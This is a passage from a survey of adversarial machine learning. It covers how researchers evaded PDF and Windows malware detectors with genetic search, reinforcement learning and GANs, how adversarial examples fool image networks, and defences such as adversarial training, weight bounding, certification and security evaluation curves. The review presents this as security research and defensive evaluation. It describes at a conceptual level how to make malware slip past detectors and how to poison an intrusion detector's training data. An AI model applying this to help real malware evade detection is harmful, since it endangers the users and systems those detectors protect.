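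Xu and colleagues tested this on 500 malicious files against local copies of PDFrate and the RBF detector from 2013. They call the RBF detector Hidost, though Šrndić's doctoral thesis uses that name only for a later, more general version. For each detector, the search found versions of all 500 files that evaded detection and still worked. On one desktop computer, it took about 16 minutes per file for PDFrate and 5 minutes for Hidost. The sandbox took up most of that time.

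The 2013 detector was therefore easier to evade than the random forest it was meant to improve on, at least by this measure. Of the 2,859 evasive versions found for it, 761 only added features. The earlier experiment had allowed exactly such changes and found almost none that worked. Another 2,077 combined additions with deletions, so the assumption that attackers can't remove anything was also wrong.

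The edits exploited accidental differences between malicious and benign files. In one case, adding ordinary pages lowered PDFrate's score from 0.998 to 0.43, mainly because the pages contained fonts. Most malware in the training data had no fonts, since an exploit doesn't need text. The random forest had therefore learned to associate missing fonts with malware. Xu and colleagues concluded that defenders need features tied to the malicious behaviour.

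The 500 files came from a collection of 10,980, most of which dropped out because they showed no network activity in the sandbox, so they were not a random sample. Hidost detected only 502 of the 1,384 usable files before any attack, although it had missed only 28 of 5,000 in its designers' test. The search depends heavily on the numerical score, and Xu and colleagues thought that hiding the score might make their method infeasible. Hiding it would not stop attacks prepared against another classifier, however. For 388 of the 500 files, versions evolved against Hidost also evaded PDFrate, while versions evolved against PDFrate evaded Hidost for only two.

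*Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a later method, by Dang and others, that does not need the score. It uses only whether a PDF detector accepts a file. The method counts how many random changes a file needs before the detector's decision changes, and how many before the malicious behaviour breaks. A program can use these counts as a substitute score and improve it step by step. The method evaded the detectors with every file tested.

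### Learning which edits to make

A genetic search starts over with each file, except for the sequences it reuses. Anderson and colleagues wanted a program that could learn a general strategy and apply it immediately to new files. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, tries actions and learns from rewards. The files were Windows programs, and the actions were edits that should not affect how a program runs, such as renaming its internal sections or compressing it.

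The agent receives a summary of the file in 2,350 numbers and makes up to ten edits, one at a time. It gets a reward of 10 if the detector accepts the file and 0 otherwise, and it learns to choose edits that maximise the expected reward. The detector is a set of decision trees trained on 100,000 files, and the attacker can observe only its verdicts.

After 50,000 practice edits, each agent faced 200 new files, from which the researchers excluded any that the detector already missed. They compared it with a program that chose edits at random:

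| Malware | Trained agent | Random edits |
|---|---|---|
| General collection | 24% evaded | 23% evaded |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut (a virus) | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% |

Each group had at most 200 files, so a difference of one percentage point is at most two files. The agent sometimes needed fewer edits, but most of its success came from the edits available to it, not from what it had learned. The test also favoured the agent, because the agent's summary of the file used the same features as the detector.

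Anderson and colleagues had assumed that their edits would preserve each program's function, so the attack included no check. When they later ran ten of the evasive files, only eight worked. Some malware deliberately breaks the rules of the file format, and the editing software could not handle such files correctly. Some of the reported evasions were therefore probably files that no longer worked.

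After the researchers added 1,543 evasive ransomware files to the detector's training data, the agent's success rate on ransomware fell from 12% to 8%. But the editing software left recognisable traces, such as unusual section names, so the detector may have learned to recognise edited files instead of malicious ones.

### Generating disguises with a neural network

*Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) reports a much higher success rate. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks trained against each other, one to generate examples and the other to judge them. Hu and Tan's system, MalGAN, uses one network to disguise malware and the other as a surrogate for the detector under attack.

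Each program is a list of 160 yes-or-no features recording which system functions it calls. The generator receives this list and ten random numbers, which let it produce different disguises for the same program. It can add functions but not remove any. The target detector labels the disguised malware along with some benign programs, and the surrogate learns to reproduce those labels. The generator then adjusts its own weights to minimise the average of

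log D(G(m, z))

where m is the malware, z the random numbers, G the disguised version and D the surrogate's estimate of the probability that it is malicious. The two networks repeat these steps in turn. Because the surrogate has a gradient, the method also works against targets without one, such as decision trees.

Hu and Tan tested six kinds of detector, which caught between 92% and 96% of the original malware. When the attacker and the detector trained on separate data, the detectors caught at most 2.11% of the disguised versions, and most of the detectors caught almost none.

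However, these versions were only feature lists. Hu and Tan didn't build or run any programs, so they didn't confirm that the lists corresponded to working malware. The attacker also had to know all 160 features, and the objective didn't penalise additions, so the generator could add any number of features. The result may also be fragile. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019), which rebuilt the system from the published design, reports a case in which the detector classified all the generated examples correctly. It suggests trying more stable ways of training the networks.

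The success rates of the three methods measure different things:

| | Xu and colleagues | Anderson and colleagues | Hu and Tan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker observes | Numerical score | Verdict only | Verdict, with the features known |
| Program optimises | Lower score with behaviour intact | Expected reward for evasion | Surrogate's estimate that the input is malicious |
| Check on function | Sandbox run for each version | None during the attack; 8 of 10 files ran afterwards | None; only additions allowed |
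| Result | All 500 files evaded both detectors | 10% to 24% of files evaded | Detection fell to 2.11% or less |

Xu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence, because they counted only files whose malicious behaviour they had observed. Their attacker also received the most informative feedback from the detector.

### Making each change count for less

Defenders can respond by making a classifier's weights more even, as researchers had proposed for spam filters before 2010. If a malicious app has a score of 9 and the attacker can add features with a weight of −5, two additions bring the score below zero. If every weight is between −0.5 and 0.5, the attacker needs at least 19 additions.

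In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to Drebin, a malware detector for Android phones. Drebin examines an app without running it and records features such as the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses it contains. A linear SVM combines these features. Demontis and colleagues retrained the SVM with an upper and a lower limit on each weight, so that its decisions had to depend on many features.

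In tests on real apps, the secured detector withstood simulated evasion attacks better than other classifiers, including some designed for security. The added security slightly lowered the detection rate when nobody tried to evade the detector. Training was still fast enough for large data sets, which earlier secure classifiers had struggled to handle.

Whether even weights help depends on what the attacker can change. Suppose one classifier has weights of 4, 0, 0 and 0, and another has four weights of 2, so the squared weights add up to 16 in both. An attacker who can change one feature by one unit can move the first score by 4 but the second by only 2. If the attacker can change every feature by half a unit, the first score moves by 2 and the second by 4. Android features are either present or absent, so an attacker can't change them all slightly, and even weights are a sensible defence.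 In images, where an attacker can alter every pixel a little, even weights could make the classifier more vulnerable.

The secured detector also counts against a hypothesis that Šrndić and Laskov suggested in 2013, that a classifier people can interpret is bound to be easier to evade. In their results, decision trees were the easiest to evade and the RBF model seemed to resist. Drebin's secured version is still linear, so an analyst can list the features that contributed most to a verdict, yet it is harder to evade than the original. Its protection applies to attackers who add a limited number of features. Demontis and colleagues left out malware that encrypts or thoroughly obfuscates its code, because a detector that never runs the app can't detect what such code does.

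## From evading filters to adversarial examples in deep networks

In the year that Biggio and colleagues used gradients to evade PDF detectors, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) ran a similar calculation on deep networks, which are neural networks with many layers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* showed that changes too small to see could make such a network label ordinary photographs as ostriches. The researchers wanted to find out what image classifiers learn, not to simulate an attacker.

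### Looking for the smallest change

Researchers at the time often interpreted a network by collecting the images that most strongly activated one of its units. Szegedy and colleagues found that random combinations of units picked out groups of images that looked just as meaningful, which cast doubt on interpreting units one at a time. They then examined how a network classifies slightly altered versions of an image. Researchers usually assumed that a network that classifies new photographs well would still recognize a bus after a tiny change to the photograph.

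To test this, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network f give image x a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖, subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖ is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The exact answer is hard to compute for a deep network, so they minimised

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is low when the network strongly favours l, and c sets how much the size of the change counts. They tried different values of c to find a small change that still produced the wrong label.

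The group found nearly invisible changes for every image they tried, although, according to Biggio and Roli, they had expected large changes to the background or the object's shape. For AlexNet, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, the average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of 255 grey levels. Random noise did far less damage. With a standard deviation of 1, it made handwritten digits barely legible, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. It got none of the deliberately altered digits right, although those changes were only about a sixteenth as large.

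A simulated spammer is trying to deliver an advertisement and is penalized for each change to it. The experiment by Szegedy and colleagues had no attacker who stood to gain from having an image mislabeled as an ostrich. The researchers kept the changes small so that a picture of a bus would still show a bus and any new label would be a mistake. A spammer, by contrast, limits changes so that customers can still understand the message.

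### The smallest change and the most confident error

The 2013 attack on PDF detectors fixed a budget for changes and looked for the lowest score within it. The two problems are close relatives, but they measure different things:

| | Smallest change | Most confident error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | The label must change | The change must stay within a budget |
| Search aims for | The least distance from the original | The largest lead of a wrong class over the right one |
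| Result for one input | Its distance from the decision boundary | How badly the classifier fails at that budget |
| Usual summary | Average distance | Accuracy at each budget |

Biggio and Roli recommend testing security with attacks that use all the changes an attacker is allowed, because an attacker who can make 50 changes has no reason to stop at the first one that works. They regard the smallest change that fools a classifier as a measure of its sensitivity, and warn that it supports guarantees only about an average change.

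Suppose one classifier has two inputs that lie 1 and 9 units from the boundary, and another has two that both lie 5 units away. The average distance is 5 for both, but an attacker with a budget of 2 units defeats the first classifier on half its inputs and the second on none. This problem comes from averaging the distances. Anyone who knew every distance could work out the accuracy at every budget, because an input withstands a budget exactly when its smallest successful change is larger. In practice, attacks on deep networks only approximate these distances.

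Confidence also matters to an attacker who works on a surrogate. The smallest change stops just past the surrogate's boundary, and the target's boundary may lie slightly further away. Szegedy and colleagues' own results show the effect. They divided 60,000 images of digits into two halves, trained networks on each half, and prepared changes against one of the networks:

| Change to the test images | Errors by the attacked network | Errors by a network with other layer sizes, same half | Errors by a network with the same layer sizes, other half |
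|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change (average 0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same change enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes to the images rarely fooled the network trained on other data, which misclassified about 2% of images even without them. Enlarging the changes made that network misclassify almost half the images.

### The dispute over who came first

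Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial machine learning began in 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues presented their paper at a conference. They also list methods that researchers on deep networks rediscovered. One is to attack a smooth surrogate model when the target's own gradients are useless. Another is the 2013 attack's procedure of taking repeated gradient steps within a limit on the change to the input, now known as projected gradient descent. A third is the high-confidence attack, which Carlini and Wagner used to break defences that had withstood attacks making minimal changes. Biggio corrected the date again in a keynote in October 2025, and Tekeste and colleagues describe the error as widespread.

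The early papers on deep networks show little contact between the two groups. Szegedy and colleagues cite no work on spam or malware. The closest technique they mention is hard-negative mining, in which a vision system trains again on examples it got wrong. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trace their central formula to robust optimisation and the work of the statistician Abraham Wald from 1939 onwards. They cite neither Dalvi and colleagues' game nor Globerson and Roweis's, though both are close to what they propose.

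Some deep network researchers later acknowledged the older work. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, write that machine learning security has a long history and that most research on small perturbations developed without close connections to it. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had also worked on the 2013 paper.

Papers still disagree about who deserves credit for discovering adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy and colleagues with observing them first. That is defensible, because the paper is referring to pairs of images that look identical to a person, and the digits Biggio and colleagues altered in 2013 looked different from the originals. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes two independent discoveries, one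 of which began as a security question. Biggio co-wrote that paper, but its account fits the evidence. It is also consistent with the field having begun in the spam research of the early 2000s.

The 2013 results on deep networks were new in several ways. They covered ImageNet classifiers and a network with about a billion parameters, while the PDF attack used small networks and about 100 keyword counts. The changes to the images were invisible. The altered images also fooled networks with different architectures, whereas Biggio and colleagues had trained a surrogate of the same type as the target. The results also raised a new scientific question about what the networks had learned. Researchers knew that a spam filter only counts words, but many had hoped that deep networks learned something like the concept of a bus. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens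 and Szegedy (2014) compared what the networks had learned to a Potemkin village, a façade, because it worked well only on naturally occurring data.

### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with the arithmetic of a linear classifier. If an attacker adds a change η to input x, the score becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Suppose the attacker can move each feature by at most ε. The most damaging choice moves every feature by exactly ε, in the direction that its weight's sign indicates. With n features whose weights have an average size of m, the score then shifts by

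ε × m × n

The largest change to any one feature is still ε, but the total effect grows with the number of features. If the average weight is 0.1 and each pixel moves by 0.01, the score shifts by 1 for an image with 1,000 pixels and by 100 for one with 100,000. An image attacker can combine the small effects of thousands of lightly weighted pixels, just as the spammer in the toy example combined the effects of two heavily weighted words.

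Deep networks aren't linear, but their designers often choose components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the network's loss as if it were linear near the input and took a single step:

η = ε × sign(slope of the loss with respect to x)

They called this the fast gradient sign method. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Carlini and Wagner point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that the method was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest change.

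The success of such a crude step supports the linear explanation, as do the 2013 experiments. In those experiments, it took an average change of 0.062 to fool one purely linear digit classifier, about the same as the 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers. But the linear approximation holds only close to the input. Mądry and colleagues found that for larger values of ε, networks trained to resist the single-step attack had no resistance to an attack that took several steps.

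### Adversarial training

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried adding altered examples to the training data, mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary digits. Computing the smallest changes was too slow for wide use. The fast method made it practical to compute new attacks throughout training, and Goodfellow and colleagues minimised

½ loss(θ, x, y) + ½ loss(θ, x + η, y)

where θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. The attack η is recalculated as the weights change. Errors on attacks made with the fast method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and errors on unaltered digits fell slightly too.

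Mądry and colleagues left out the ordinary half and stated the aim as a single formula:

minimise over θ: the average of [ maximum over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The set S contains every change the attacker is allowed to make. In their experiments, each pixel could move by at most ε. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the designer's. Training alternates between them:

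1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance of a training image.
2. Take several steps of projected gradient descent, each chosen to raise the loss.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the resulting image.
4. Continue with other training images.

If the loss is smooth, adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on the worst-case image also reduces the worst-case loss, by a classical theorem. Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly, and the attack used to find that image may miss it, so Mądry and colleagues tested the method by experiment. They restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several images, and it kept reaching similar loss values, though the altered images differed. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to find images with much higher loss.

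They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, with changes of up to 8 of 255 levels per colour value. Their network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly and 45.8% under the strongest attack they tried. With ordinary training, the same kind of network classified 95.2% of unaltered pictures correctly. Small networks trained with the method sometimes gave every picture the same label, though ordinary training would have made them reasonably accurate.

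Mądry and colleagues wrote of guaranteed robustness, which a low worst-case loss would provide. But if an attack misses the worst change to an input, the measured loss is too low, so Brau and colleagues say that adversarial training improves robustness without guaranteeing any.

### Three versions of the same game

For a linear classifier, the attacker's half of Mądry and colleagues' formula has an exact solution. The worst change lowers the margin, y(w·x + b), by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights. With a logistic loss, adversarial training then minimises the average of

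log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε Σ|wⱼ|))

Globerson and Roweis's deletion game has the same structure, with the damage from the worst deletion in place of ε Σ|wⱼ|. Both formulas put the worst possible damage inside the loss. The 2004 game is a more distant relative:

| | Dalvi and colleagues, 2004 | Globerson and Roweis, 2006 | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker wants | The value of delivery minus the cost of changes | The highest loss for the classifier | The highest loss for the classifier |
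| Limit on changes | None fixed; the attacker stops when changes cost more than delivery is worth | At most K deleted features | Any change in S, such as ε per pixel |
| Inputs the attacker alters | Spam only | Every input | Every input |
| Attacker responds to | The plain filter | The weights being trained | The weights being trained |
| Attacker's problem | Solved exactly after rounding | Solved exactly | Approximated by gradient steps |
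| Designer's response | One correction to the probabilities | Weights with the lowest worst-case loss | Weights with the lowest worst-case loss |

The two later games have a clear advantage for the designer because they train against attacks on the filter being built. Dalvi and colleagues' corrected filter was prepared for an attack on its predecessor, so an attacker who studied the new filter could respond differently.

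They also defend inputs that nobody would attack, such as legitimate mail, which the attacker in the 2004 game did not alter. A spam filter trained with Mądry and colleagues' unmodified formula would use part of its capacity on legitimate mail disguised as spam.

The form of the limit on the attacker's changes also determines which weights are safe, as with Demontis and colleagues' Android detector. Biggio and Roli credit Xu and others with proving the general result for linear SVMs, that training against a bounded worst case is equivalent to adding a particular penalty on the weights.

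### What a fixed distance leaves out

In the terms of the 2004 game, a distance limit is a very simple cost function that makes every change within the limit free and all others impossible. It includes no gain for the attacker to weigh against the cost. If distance is the number of altered words, misspelling a product's name costs as much as adding "campus". A limit of 20 words also excludes a spammer who would willingly add 200 words of padding.

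Gilmer and colleagues examined how well this assumption fits real threats. Well over 50 defence papers had used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image from the test data and may change it only within a small distance. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make an indistinguishable change, and found none. They describe several looser kinds of constraint:

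| What the attacker must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Keep the content recognisable | Illegally streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Avoid arousing suspicion | Wearing a disguise past a face recognition camera and a guard |
| Deliver a payload | Sending spam or malware |
| Nothing in particular | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Attackers don't always need to keep their changes to an input small. Someone streaming a pirated match can crop the picture to evade detection, because viewers will tolerate it. Spammers and malware authors can write their inputs from scratch, so there may be no original to resemble. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, though research on stop signs often assumed subtle alterations.

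Distance is also a poor measure of how similar images look to people. Shifting an image by one pixel is hard to notice but counts as a large change by the usual measures, and two images equally far from an original can look very different. Mądry and colleagues themselves left the task of finding better measures of perceptual similarity to later work.

Gilmer and colleagues proposed a simple check, the test set attack, in which the attacker submits an unaltered input and hopes the classifier gets it wrong. Many defences make this attack more likely to succeed. Mądry and colleagues' network misclassified 12.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 4.8% for the ordinarily trained network, so an attacker who could only submit natural pictures would succeed more than twice as often.

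They then attacked Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, which had withstood many attacks within its distance limit. When they altered only the background of each image, without limit, the classifier got every image wrong, though a person could still read the digits. Drawing a random line across the image also worked well, and took a median of six queries and no knowledge of the model.

#### Replies to the critique

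Goodfellow disagreed with part of the paper he co-wrote, which includes his alternative view. He argued that the error rate on a random test set isn't enough to judge how secure a classifier is, because an attacker also cares whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. Designers should estimate the conditions in which they will use a model, including how often someone will attack it.

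Mądry and colleagues' figures show how this works. Suppose the ordinary network gets 95.2% of unaltered pictures right and none of the attacked ones. If a share p of all inputs are attacks, the robust network is more accurate when

87.3(1 − p) + 45.8p > 95.2(1 − p)

which is true when p is above about 15%. An ordinary photo-sorting program would never see that many attacks. A service that filters prohibited images might, though its attackers wouldn't keep to 8 levels per colour value.

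Goodfellow also defended research on small changes as basic science that may help security later. The 2014 paper had used distance limits as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, in the hope that solutions would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues reported that by 2018 the best solutions mostly optimised the distance measure directly and didn't seem to carry over. The concern persists in *Auto-ART* (2026), which tests ten CIFAR-10 models under three measures of distance because a model that scores well under one can fail under another.

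Brau and colleagues justify the research by treating an adversarial example as the worst case of a noisy input, which matters for reliability whether or not anyone intends harm. This answers the objection that no attacker needs invisible changes, but it doesn't help a designer who wants to stop pirated streams or spam.

### Robust accuracy and its price

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly no matter how an attacker changes them within the budget. Researchers usually estimate it by running attacks. The main public leaderboard, described in *RobustBench*, uses a standard set of attacks, only some of which use the model's gradients.

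A high robust accuracy says little about what the defence costs. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained models from this leaderboard with ordinary ones. The last two columns show how many percentage points of ordinary accuracy the robust models lacked on average:

| Images and budget | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to a similar network |
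|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per colour value | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of ten. The last column is the better guide to the effect of adversarial training, because the best ordinary models also have better designs. About half of the comparisons in that column use a related network rather than an identical one. Keeping only the comparisons between identical networks reduces the gap on CIFAR-100 to 14.0 points.

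These averages include models from as early as 2018. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison classifies 93.6% of ordinary pictures correctly and 75.28% under attack. Mądry and colleagues reported 87.3% and 45.8% at the same attack budget. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on ordinary pictures, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different model as the most robust, but that model has the same WideResNet-94-16 design.

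Biggio said in 2025 that the field had made only small progress in over 20 years, partly because reliable evaluation is difficult. A rise from 46% to 75% is substantial by the leaderboard's measure. But the pictures are tiny and the attacker can make only small changes to them, and such changes still cause errors on about a quarter of them.

### Certified robustness

A failed attack doesn't prove that no successful one exists, so robust accuracy measured by attacks is an upper bound on the true value. A certificate proves that no change up to a certain size can alter the model's label for a particular input. The share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and certifies for the whole budget is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

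The toy spam filter shows what a certificate looks like. The best single change leaves the stock tip with a score of 2, so no change to one word can get it past the filter. This is easy to prove because the filter is linear. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain similar proofs for deep networks:

- Verification turns the network and the allowed changes into a set of constraints for a program to solve. An exact answer is NP-complete for common networks, so recent methods solve a simplified version that sometimes returns "unknown".
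- Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. A clearer majority gives a larger certified distance. The guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, and the many runs take time.
- Lipschitz-bounded networks limit how quickly the scores can change. They certify an input in a single run.

The third method depends on a number L, the Lipschitz constant. If the input moves by a straight-line distance d, the list of class scores moves by at most L × d. The label is therefore safe for any change smaller than

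(highest score − second-highest score) / (L × √2)

With L = 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the certified distance is about 0.35. Multiplying the limits for the individual layers gives an upper limit on L. Szegedy and colleagues calculated these limits for AlexNet's eight main layers in 2013, and their product is about 790,000. With that value for L and the same two scores, the certified distance would be less than 0.000001. The upper limit may greatly overstate how fast the scores change, so a large one doesn't prove that attacks exist. Designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks usually build every layer with a constant of 1, which keeps the product at 1, and then train for large differences between the scores.

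A certificate guarantees that a network's label will stay the same under small changes to the input, but the label may still be wrong. If the network calls a bus an ostrich, the certificate only guarantees that it will do the same for every similar picture. The guarantee applies only within a set distance of the original input, so it doesn't cover cropped videos or fallen stop signs.

The certified distances are also small. Researchers working on Lipschitz-bounded networks often use a straight-line distance of 36/255. The leaderboard's budget of 8/255 per colour value allows changes to a CIFAR-10 picture of up to about 12 times that distance.

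Large photographs have been the main weakness of this approach. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends it to networks with a billion parameters and reports that larger models continue to perform better on ImageNet. It considers distances of 36/255 and 1, the second of which is common in work on randomised smoothing. Even the larger distance, spread uniformly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each colour value by less than one level in 255. Each distance also required a separately trained network, so a designer has to decide before training how strong an attacker to expect.

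## Using simulated attacks to test a classifier

Because certificates are limited, designers usually judge a system's security by attacking it. Simulated attacks can expose weaknesses before deployment and help a designer choose between classifiers. They are much less reliable as evidence that a classifier is secure, as researchers learned by breaking dozens of published defences.

### Reacting to attacks and anticipating them

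The developers of image spam filters relied on reactive security, responding to attacks that had already happened. Proactive security means simulating likely attacks before releasing the system. Real attackers then need more time and skill to find a weakness, which lengthens each round of the arms race but doesn't end it.

Biggio and Roli recommend the proactive approach but note that reacting to attacks can be cheaper and more effective in some applications. A defender can react by collecting new attacks with honeypots, retraining often and having experts check the classifier's decisions. Designers also need to be able to react because they can't simulate an attack that nobody has thought of.

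### From an attacker model to test data

In 2014, Biggio, Fumera and Roli turned the proactive approach into a general procedure in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*. It has four steps:

1. Describe the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and work out the best attack under those assumptions.
2. State how the attack changes the data, including the share of each class that the attacker controls.
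3. Build training and test sets with those properties.
4. Train and test the classifier on them in the usual way.

For the second step, they treat each class as a mixture of altered and unaltered examples. The probability of seeing input x in class y becomes

p(x | y) = P(altered | y) · p(x | y, altered) + P(unaltered | y) · p(x | y, unaltered)

Designers rarely have a formula for the altered examples, but a collection of simulated ones is enough. To build a data set, a program picks a class at random, decides at random whether the attacker has altered the example, and draws it from the matching collection. If half of 1,000 test messages are spam and the spammer disguises 40% of those, the test set will contain about 200 disguised messages. Designers alter only the test set to simulate an evasion attack, and only the training set to simulate a poisoning attack.

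The designer then repeats the test with increasingly strong attacks, for example by letting the spammer change more words. Plotting the classifier's performance against the strength of the attack gives a security evaluation curve. Ordinary testing gives only the first point on this curve, where the attack strength is zero.

The researchers simulated attacks on eight linear spam filters, four SVMs and four logistic regression models, with vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. They trained the filters on 10,000 messages from a public collection and tested them on the next 10,000. The simulated spammer knew all the weights and changed the most heavily weighted words first. The researchers measured how much spam each filter caught across all false positive rates up to 10%.

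Without an attack, the eight filters performed about equally well. As the spammer was allowed to change more words per message, the filters declined at very different rates, until they caught no spam at 30 to 50 changed words, depending on the filter. Between these extremes, logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the best at every strength of attack, but ordinary testing would have given a designer no reason to choose it.

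A second case study tested the common belief that an impostor must fake both face and fingerprint to fool a system that checks both. The researchers used recorded similarity scores from 517 people. To simulate a perfect fake, they replaced an impostor's score for one trait with the real user's score. At a setting that accepted 90% of genuine users, the system accepted 0.1% of impostors without a fake, 10% of those with a perfect copy of the face, and about 70% of those with a perfect copy of the fingerprint. The researchers acknowledged that assuming perfect fakes may be too pessimistic.

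### When the curves cross

The third case study shows why the more accurate classifier can be the worse choice. The system is an intrusion detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags anything unusual. It describes each packet by how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in it, and retrains regularly on recent traffic.

An attacker can exploit the retraining by taking a packet from a planned intrusion and shuffling its bytes. The shuffled packet is harmless, so other security software is unlikely to remove it from the training data. But it has the same byte counts as the real intrusion, so a detector trained on it may later classify the intrusion as normal.

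The researchers compared two versions of the detector, both one-class SVMs with an RBF kernel. They differed only in γ, the setting that determines how quickly a training example's influence fades with distance:

| Share of attack packets in the training data | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Slightly better | Slightly worse |
| About 1% | Falls below the other version | Almost unchanged |
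| Above 30% | Far worse | Begins to decline very slightly |

With γ = 0.5, the detector's score has a separate peak around each training example, including the attacker's. The real intrusions fall on those peaks, so the detector accepts many of them. With γ = 0.01, each example influences a wide area and the bulk of normal traffic determines the score's overall shape, so a few unusual packets have little effect.

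The training set held 20,000 normal packets, so an attacker could reach the point where the curves cross by inserting only about 200 packets. The researchers recommended γ = 0.01 unless the designer thinks an attacker couldn't realistically insert that many. The curves show how well each choice would perform against attacks of different strengths, but the designer still has to estimate how strong an attack to expect.

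The simulation gave the attack packets exactly the same byte counts as the intrusions in the test set, and nobody built or sent real packets. The researchers note that such results depend on the data used, and that a general procedure can give only broad guidance on simulating attacks in a particular application.

### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that a classifier has a weakness, but a classifier that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to another. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower bound.

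Suppose a designer tests 100 images. A certificate proves that no allowed attack can fool the classifier on 25 of them, and the best available attack fools it on 40. The robust accuracy is then between 25% and 60%. If a second attack fools it on 35 images, including 15 that the first attack missed, the upper bound falls to 45%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends combining attacks this way, because a real attacker can use whichever one works on a given input.

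A weak attack can leave the upper bound far too high, as it did for Šrndić and Laskov's PDF detector. Researchers working on deep networks have also repeatedly relied on weak attacks.

### Defensive distillation

One of the best-known examples is defensive distillation, which Papernot and others published in 2016. It changes the last step of a neural network, which converts a score zᵢ for each class into a probability:

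P(class i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

The number T is called the temperature, and a high value makes the probabilities more even. The designer trains one network at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses its probabilities as labels for a second network of the same shape. One image's label might be "80% seven, 20% one". The designer trains the second network at the same temperature, but then runs it at temperature 1.

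Defensive distillation looked effective, cutting the success rate of an existing attack from 95% to 0.5%. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also withstood the fast gradient sign method. The same month, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner slightly modified a standard attack and made a distilled network give a chosen wrong label to 96.4% of handwritten digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, they then introduced three new attacks that succeeded every time on both digits and CIFAR-10 pictures.

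The earlier attacks had failed because of rounding. A network trained at a temperature of 100 compensates by learning scores about 100 times as large as usual. If two classes' scores would normally differ by 5, the less likely class has a probability of about 0.7%. With the larger scores, the difference is about 500 and the probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient also becomes zero, so an attack that follows it has no direction to move in. Dividing the scores by 100 before calculating the gradient fixed one of the failed attacks.

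The network itself had hardly become more robust. The average change needed to make a digit classifier choose a randomly selected wrong label rose only from 1.76 to 2.2 in straight-line distance. The fast gradient sign method still failed after the scores had returned to their normal size, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. The network would have looked secure to a designer who tested it only with that attack.

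### Defences that hide the gradient

Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the network, but none offered a proof. Seven of them relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, which means that the defence's design makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's designers had set. The results for some of them were:

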